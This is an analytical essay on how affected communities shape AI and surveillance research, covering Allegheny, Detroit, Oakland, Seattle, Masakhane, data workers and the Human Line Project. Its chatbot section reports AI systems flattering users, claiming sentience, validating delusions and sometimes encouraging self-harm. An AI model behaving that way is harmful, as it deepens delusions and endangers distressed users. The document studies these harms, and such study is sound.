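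HRDAG cites the Allegheny audit as an example of public involvement improving inference, but "public" is a stretch given who did the work. A project in Chicago is better evidence. The Invisible Institute, a journalism organisation, obtained complaints against the city's police through a lawsuit, and hundreds of volunteers sorted them by hand. HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* reports that volunteers recognised sexual assaults in complaints that police had summarised as improper searches, for example. Data scientists then trained a model on the volunteers' categories, which changed what was measured.

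The volunteers had come to label data, but they also raised a new question when they noticed how often people complained that police had not responded to reports of missing persons. Two members of the project investigated this without needing approval from any police department, and their work won a Pulitzer Prize.

Price writes that she and Matias hoped to show that involvement does not weaken the science. Their article is a perspective based on earlier research and on cases, including their own. It makes a good argument for what involvement *can* add, but cases chosen this way can't show how often it does.

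### What officials write down

Objections are unlikely to shape the next evaluation if nobody records them. Pandey and Saxena argue that public agencies tend to record input that fits their forms and lose the input that would constrain them most, especially calls not to use a system. They call this the "legibility trap", after the political scientist James Scott's idea that states simplify what they govern to administer it. An official can count meetings and log a comment about privacy, but may have no category for a parent's objection that nobody should score families. A kinder facilitator will not help, because officials fix the categories in advance.

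Pandey and Saxena read 22 documents about the Allegheny tool, police face recognition in Detroit and surveillance technology in Oakland. They noted who speaks in each document, how officials describe the public's contribution, how they justify decisions, where the public's views appear, and what is missing. Their leading example from Allegheny is the county's statement that community engagement "has been a priority", which gives the number of meetings but not what anyone said at them. They also note that affected families do not appear as participants in any of the documents.

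The Allegheny documents support the argument less clearly than this suggests. Hornby Zeller Associates mention "consumer groups" among the audiences at the community meetings, and these may have included parents. The county's 2024 review, which appears to be one of the 22 documents, lists the objections of Stapleton's participants, including the proposal to give families the money. Officials therefore recorded a challenge to the tool's premise, but they said the concerns "did not appear justified" and discussed them as a gap between perception and reality. This better supports a milder version of the argument, that an agency can record an objection accurately and still treat it as a misunderstanding to correct instead of a question to study.

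A missing objection is harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody raised it at the meeting, or officials answered it on the spot, or they argued about it for weeks without taking minutes. Pandey and Saxena try to guard against this by counting something as missing only if another document shows that people had said it. But all eight of their Allegheny documents came from the county or people it had hired. They rely on the 2019 workshops for what families thought, and seven of the eight documents date from that year or earlier, so most of the documents' writers could not have read the workshop results. Minutes of the six meetings, or interviews with people who attended, would be a much better test.

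Detroit officials heard the objection. Police signed a contract for face-recognition software in 2017 without a council vote, and campaigners spent years opposing it. When the contract came up for extension in September 2020, Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that it was using biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The councillor James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena read this as turning a criticism of racial surveillance into one preference among others. That reading is plausible, but losing a vote is different from being left out of the record. The account of the exchange also comes from a local radio station, so it can't show what the council's minutes left out.

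The campaign did lead to a 2021 Detroit ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before police deploy new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

Oakland is a partial exception to the legibility trap. After residents organised against a surveillance centre at the port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Under a later ordinance, before the city acquires any surveillance technology, the council must consider the commission's recommendation and decide that the benefits outweigh the costs. The council therefore has to consider whether to use a system at all. That question was missing from Allegheny's call for proposals, and none of the 80 design projects in the 2023 review left it to participants. Pandey and Saxena attribute the difference to four conditions: a power to refuse written into law beforehand, a reviewing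 body outside the police, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly reports.

However, the commission only advises the council, which holds the power to refuse. The commission's nine members are volunteers with no full-time staff to collect information from city departments. By 2021, a lawsuit had accused the police and the City Attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested.

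## Research that users and communities began themselves

Oakland's advisory commission can question a surveillance system before the city buys it. People already harmed by a product have to start differently, and some gather evidence themselves. At that point, they are plainly the ones choosing the research question. They may lose control of it once researchers, lawyers and funders become involved, and they may also find nobody willing to pursue it.

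### How chatbot delusions became a research subject

In March 2025 a man in Quebec City told his family that he had used ChatGPT to create an AI that was sentient and capable of love. He was soon in a psychiatric hospital, where the chatbot wrote that it would never leave him. His relative Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old business coach, wanted to know how this could happen to someone with no history of mental illness. *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025) reports that Brisson wrote two questionnaires and sent them to more than 100 people who had posted about similar episodes, mostly on Reddit. Ten people answered in the first week, and six described hospital stays or deaths.

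At the end of March, Brisson launched the Human Line Project, a support and advocacy group. Futurism's *Reality Check* dates the founding to the summer, but the group was already documenting cases in April. The questionnaires were rough research, but a relative of an affected person designed them, and no sponsor asked for them.

Two later studies used material that came through the group. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed users' conversations, and *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports that people had submitted on the group's website. The table lists both studies in order with other events that could have drawn researchers to the subject.

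| Date | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, asks in a journal editorial whether chatbots could cause delusions in people prone to psychosis | Clinician |
| October 2024 | The mother of Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide at 14, sues the chatbot company Character.AI | Family and lawyers |
| March 2025 | Brisson sends out his questionnaires | Relative |
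| April 2025 | OpenAI lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats, and acknowledges that an update had made it too flattering | Developer |
| June 2025 | The New York Times describes users whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions | Press |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sue OpenAI, and the company describes changes for users in distress | Family, lawyers and developer |
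| September 2025 | Moore and colleagues begin asking users for chat logs | Researchers |
| October 2025 | OpenAI publishes results from new mental-health tests | Developer |
| November 2025 | Two legal groups file seven more lawsuits against OpenAI | Users, families and lawyers |
| December 2025 | 42 state attorneys general demand safeguards from chatbot developers | Officials |
| March 2026 | The study of chat logs appears | Researchers |
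| September 2026 | The study of the group's reports appears | Researchers |

Brisson asked the question early, but Østergaard had raised it a year and a half before, when there were hardly any cases to study.

### The questions that members asked

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, received one of the questionnaires. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT about pi and spent the next three weeks believing he had discovered mathematics that could break encryption. He and Brisson found others like themselves, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that the support group began as a handful of people chatting on Reddit.

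Futurism, a technology news site that visited the group when it had about two dozen active members, reports that they soon noticed two patterns. Many of the crises had begun or worsened in late April and early May 2025, around the time OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory. Words such as "recursion", "glyph" and "spiral" also kept appearing in the conversations of people who had never met. A software developer who had watched a friend's family fall apart searched the web for such words and found hundreds of pages and manifestos by people who seemed to be in similar trouble.

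Researchers could have studied both patterns by comparing conversations with and without the extended memory, or by investigating why separate conversations ended up with the same vocabulary. The two published studies touch on these subjects but investigate neither. Moore and colleagues labelled messages about awakening, emergence and consciousness but did not try to explain the shared words. Morrin and colleagues note that the reported harms clustered in the middle of 2025, soon after the memory change and the flattering update. However, only 86 of their 185 reports gave a month, and the cluster might simply reflect growing use of chatbots.

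The members' most pressing question was how to help people affected by delusions. Brooks told Futurism that the group existed to be a safety net for people dealing with the aftermath, and to help others break out of delusions they were still in. He stopped believing ChatGPT's claims himself after he checked them with Google's chatbot, Gemini, which eventually responded that they were impossible. Another member, James, had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. He began to doubt his mission when he read about Brooks in the New York Times, according to KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). The group also uses a conversation method that is used with people who have other forms of psychosis. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes the method as learning, empathising, agreeing and partnering.

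Moderators say they have helped several people who were on the verge of a crisis. Neither study attempted a trial of their method, or even a careful comparison of how people recovered, though either would be very useful to frightened families. Morrin and colleagues found recovery mentioned in only 8 reports, and the two raters of each report often disagreed about whether it mentioned recovery.

### What researchers did with the logs and the reports

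Moore and colleagues recruited participants through a survey, public announcements, journalists and the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details from the logs it passed on. They obtained usable logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages. Team members read samples, drew up 53 possible labels and cut them to 28, with help from a psychiatrist on the team and existing clinical questionnaires. A language model then applied the labels, and the researchers checked 560 of its decisions by hand.

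The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56 percent of these, and encouraged or enabled it after about 10 percent. These figures describe 19 very bad experiences. They can't be used to estimate how common such experiences are, because the team left out logs with no apparent delusions.

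Users supplied the logs, and researchers wrote the question and every label. Moore also had the general question before the group helped him. In April 2025, when the Human Line Project was a few weeks old, he and other colleagues had published tests in which chatbots encouraged delusional statements. But the logs made it possible to ask how a user and a chatbot arrive at a delusion over thousands of messages. As with VizWiz, users' material exposed a gap in the existing tests, which mostly looked at how a model answers a prompt written for the test.

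The group had more influence on the second study. The group's form collected 237 responses between August 2025 and February 2026, of which 185 were detailed enough to use. Clinicians at King's College London decided what to look for and coded the responses, without setting hypotheses in advance. Brisson is a co-author, credited with preparing the data and providing resources. The group's agreement with the college limited use of the data to this one non-commercial study, so the group gave up less control than a user who hands her conversations to a company.

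The clinicians could only code what people had written, much of it in response to the group's form. The form had direct questions for relatives about whether the person had said the AI was conscious and whether the person had withdrawn from other people. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme, in 47 of the 102 reports that clearly described delusions, and isolation appeared in 57 percent of all reports. These results are plausible, but people are more likely to mention something when they are asked about it, so the group affected the measures as well as the data.

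Morrin and colleagues call their findings a preliminary signal, not evidence of how often chatbots cause harm. That seems right, because people came to the website to report harm and nobody verified what they reported.

### Press coverage, lawsuits and clinicians

Researchers would probably have studied chatbot delusions even without the support group, because psychiatrists were beginning to see patients who had them. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes one such patient, a man who had turned to a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. But the case report compares him with people in the news, which suggests that reporters had helped to define what doctors were looking for.

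Researchers who designed tests also relied on the press. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) built simulated users from news stories and lawsuits, including the case of a Belgian man who had talked to a chatbot for six weeks. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) took its cases from newspapers, court filings and a clinical report. The people in these cases had no say in what researchers asked, and several had died.

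The press and the courts often got their cases from the same users, so they were not wholly separate causes. Brooks told the New York Times his story as a warning to others, and the Human Line Project also referred him to the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the two groups behind the November lawsuits. Setzer's mother, however, had sued before the Human Line Project existed, and her case had already attracted wide coverage.

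The evidence best supports the view that affected people helped to change the research agenda, but that clinicians and computer scientists chose most of the questions in the published studies. Users and families supplied the cases, those who had organised gave researchers access to people and logs, and reporters and lawyers made the subject hard to ignore.

### What OpenAI began to test

It is clearer when OpenAI responded than why. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the company said it was already working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). That was after the first wave of press coverage but before most of the lawsuits. In September, the company promised parental controls in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) and said it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before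 answering.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, reports that more than 170 mental-health experts helped improve the model and that undesirable responses fell by 65 to 80 percent. According to The Decoder, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27 to 92 percent on prompts related to psychosis, from 50 to 97 percent on emotional dependence, and from 77 to 91 percent on suicide. OpenAI scored its own model on its own prompts, so the scores are better evidence of what the company now measures than of how safe a distressed user is.

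OpenAI did change what it measures. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, it planned to include psychosis, mania, self-harm and emotional dependence in the safety tests of future models. It has since worked on recognising risks that become clear only over a long conversation, which is how many of the reported crises developed. At first, it limited that work to self-harm and harm to others, and did not include delusions as such.

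This change in a company's agenda has lasted. OpenAI says clinical experts helped it decide what a good reply looks like, but it gives no comparable account of asking people who had come out of a delusion what might have helped them do so sooner.

Developers have also paid for some of the outside research. In August 2026 Moore and several of the same colleagues published *DelusionEval*, a test of chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, with support from OpenAI's mental-health grant programme and from Google. OpenAI had also contributed to the study of the logs. Companies therefore funded research on questions that could embarrass them, which should be rare if the sponsor objection is right. But it took two years of deaths, headlines and lawsuits to produce this exception, and the companies were cooperating with researchers they had not recruited.

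Other users wanted to keep GPT-4o, the model in most of the logs that Moore and colleagues could trace to a particular version. When OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, many people protested that they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Those users might have asked what happens to people when a company withdraws a model they are attached to. Users in the logs also repeatedly feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot, so the two groups' questions are related.

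### Seattle's Algorithmic Equity Toolkit

Unlike the chatbot users, who started with a shared experience but no research method, researchers in Seattle used participatory action research with organisations that already campaigned on surveillance. A city ordinance passed in 2017 required officials to describe surveillance technologies and hear public comment before the council approved them. Three researchers at the University of Washington found that officials sometimes failed to recognise that these technologies depended on algorithms. In those cases, residents were not told about the algorithms and could hardly object to them.

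In *Toward Situated Interventions for Algorithmic Equity*, Katell, Young and colleagues (2020) describe how they developed a toolkit with community groups, including the ACLU of Washington. A university summer programme in data science supported the work. The toolkit contains a definition of AI for use in policy debates, a flowchart for deciding whether a technology fits that definition, a worksheet for breaking a system into parts, and questions to put to officials and vendors.

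The researchers had brought the general idea, but the groups changed its purpose. Academics usually prefer results that apply widely, but the groups had more use for material about Seattle. They also objected to treating bias as the main problem. If the problem is that a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with Black faces, better data looks like the solution, and nobody has to ask whether the police should have the system at all. People could put the toolkit's questions to an official at a public meeting, where it was still possible to refuse the technology.

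The community groups took a question that campaigners against surveillance technology had raised long before 2019 and brought it into a research project that might otherwise have produced another way to detect bias. The ACLU of Washington published the toolkit on its website, and some of its staff co-wrote a second paper about it in 2021. Later researchers have cited the work often, mainly for its lessons about participation, but this is a weaker form of lasting influence than residents of another city using the toolkit to stop a purchase.

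### Masakhane's translation benchmarks

Masakhane, whose name means "we build together" in isiZulu, started in 2019 because few researchers worked on machine translation for African languages. Its South African founders, Jade Abbott and Laura Martinus, invited speakers of these languages to join, with or without training in the field. In *Participatory AI Research Network* (2026), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research lists Masakhane among the projects that inspired its members.

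The first large result was *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), by Wilhelmina Nekoto and nearly 50 co-authors. Members shared a ready-made program for training a translation model and ran it for free on Google's computers. Each member could adapt the program to their own language and publish the model's score for others to beat. Much of the training text came from religious publications, because little else existed in so many languages. Some Nigerian members therefore translated their own writing, including undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian participant gathered Damara speakers to record and translate phrases about their clothing, songs and prayers.

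The network produced benchmarks for more than 30 languages, and speakers judged the translations for about a third of them. Machine translation was an old task, and a few of these languages already had systems. For many others, nobody had published a score showing how well a machine could translate them, so researchers had no earlier result to build on. The founders chose translation as the common task, and members chose the languages and some of the texts.

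Outside researchers took up this work more readily than any of the work from Seattle. In 2022, members of the network and researchers from companies and universities organised a competition on African languages at a leading machine-translation conference. The Lacuna Fund, whose founders include the Rockefeller Foundation and Google's charitable arm, paid for some of the later datasets.

As Masakhane's members have gained recognition, they have also borrowed more of their research questions from others. IrokoBench, which Masakhane members and others released in 2024, tests language models in more than 15 African languages on logic, arithmetic and general knowledge. Its questions are human translations of questions from well-known English benchmarks. This makes scores comparable across languages and shows how much worse the models do in African ones. But the general knowledge questions cover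 American school subjects, which may not be what a speaker of Wolof or Ewe most needs a model to know.

The Huniki Federation, another project on the Coalition's list, is a network of small technology companies that use local knowledge of languages to build models for particular tasks. Its members don't assume that the goal is to add their languages to one general-purpose model, a goal that most benchmarks of such models implicitly measure progress toward.

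### The Data Workers' Inquiry

People who label data and moderate content for AI companies usually appear in research as sources of data or as interviewees. The Data Workers' Inquiry, which published its first work in 2024, invited about 15 of them to investigate their own workplaces. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist, led it with colleagues at the Weizenbaum Institute, the Technical University of Berlin and the Distributed AI Research Institute. The name recalls a questionnaire Karl Marx wrote for workers in 1880, but in this project workers also wrote the questions.

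The academics chose the general subject, recruited the workers and provided institutional support, while the workers decided what to investigate and how to present it, including as written reports, podcasts, films and comics. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, a journalist from Ethiopia who had moderated content in Nairobi, wrote about mental illness and drug dependence among African moderators. Reporters had already covered the moderators' trauma, and some moderators had gone to court over it. Their drug dependence had received much less attention, and an outside researcher would have had trouble getting anyone to talk about it.

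This project gave participants unusual freedom to choose their questions, but there is little sign that AI laboratories have changed any study because of it. Unlike a Masakhane benchmark, a podcast about a moderator's working day doesn't give other researchers a score to improve on. It may instead persuade a union or a legislator, which some of the workers would probably prefer.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research describes how workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used Turkopticon's browser plug-in to rate the people who offered them tasks. The workers wanted to avoid bad clients, and over time their ratings also became evidence about how the platform worked.

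### Who writes the questions in current evaluation projects

Three newer projects invite the people concerned to evaluate AI systems, and they differ a good deal in who asked first.

MindBench tests how language models perform in mental-health settings. Clinicians and researchers run it with the digital psychiatry division of a Boston hospital and the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy organisation. According to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, people who have lived with mental illness can rate models' replies or take a larger role in setting the project's direction. Their ratings supply data for tests that others have designed. The larger role could affect the research questions, but there is no published example of a volunteer adding a test that the clinicians had not planned. The project would be well suited to studying the Human Line Project's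 question about how to reach someone in a delusion.

The Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM) project is led by the University of Glasgow and includes researchers at several British universities. Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded programme, awarded it about £3.5 million in 2024. The researchers are developing tools and training so that people without technical expertise can audit AI systems. Participants can therefore decide which harms to look for in a system. But the researchers had named the areas of work, including health and cultural heritage, by the time the project started, so participants were not involved early in choosing which systems to audit.

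The Workers' Algorithm Observatory came closest to taking its question from the people concerned. Academics at several universities run it and build tools for workers to investigate the algorithms that set their pay and schedules. Organisers at a Colorado union of rideshare drivers were campaigning for a transparency law and wanted to know what share of each fare the company kept. To find out, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (*FairFare*, 2025) worked with the union to build a tool that collected data on more than 76,000 trips over 18 months.

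The union's organisers said the results helped shape and pass a state law in 2024 that required companies to disclose more about pay. The question was not entirely new, since others had estimated the companies' share before, but drivers had a practical use for the answer and Uber had no reason to fund the work. Outside researchers have also used the results. Alan Smith, a member of the Coalition's network, says the observatory's database of rides was very valuable in his own work. Like the Norwegian metalworkers in the 1970s, the drivers had an organisation that could state a question and use the answer.

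### Few volunteers, little money and missing records

Successful projects are easier to find than failed ones. The Coalition's list is a poor sample because organisers compiled it by asking people to share projects that inspired them. If a group of tenants started to investigate a screening algorithm and gave up when the landlord refused to answer, they would probably not publish a paper. Nobody seems to have counted such attempts, so these cases can show that users and communities are able to start research, but not how often they succeed.

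Even the surviving projects depend on a small number of people. All 76,000 trips in the Colorado data came from 45 drivers. The Human Line Project's support group has about 400 members, and around 20 attend each week. The group vets newcomers because people kept joining to mock the members. The vetting is understandable, but someone who thinks chatbots played only a small part in his breakdown may not feel very welcome.

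Brisson and a colleague had put $65,000 of their own savings into the project by November 2025 and expected to spend another $350,000 over the following year. Having no outside sponsor left them free to choose their questions, but they have their own reasons to prefer some over others, because they want to force AI companies to change by showing the harm that chatbots do. A study of people whom chatbots helped through a crisis, for example, would be less useful to their campaign.

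Outside funders seem to favour questions that companies find acceptable. Masakhane's question was the most convenient for large developers, who want their products to work in more languages, and it has attracted support from Google and a good deal of further research. The groups in Seattle asked whether a city should use a technology at all, and received only a summer programme. With so few cases, this difference could easily be a coincidence, or arise because a benchmark is easier to reuse than a local campaign. The chatbot cases also count against the pattern, since OpenAI adopted an unwelcome question once ignoring it had become expensive.

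More funding would not give the Human Line Project access to companies' chat records. By November 2025 it had documented about 240 cases, while OpenAI's figures implied that hundreds of thousands of its users might show signs of a mental-health emergency. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations with independent researchers. Without such records, the Human Line Project can ask how often chatbots lead people into delusions, but it has to rely on the companies for an answer.
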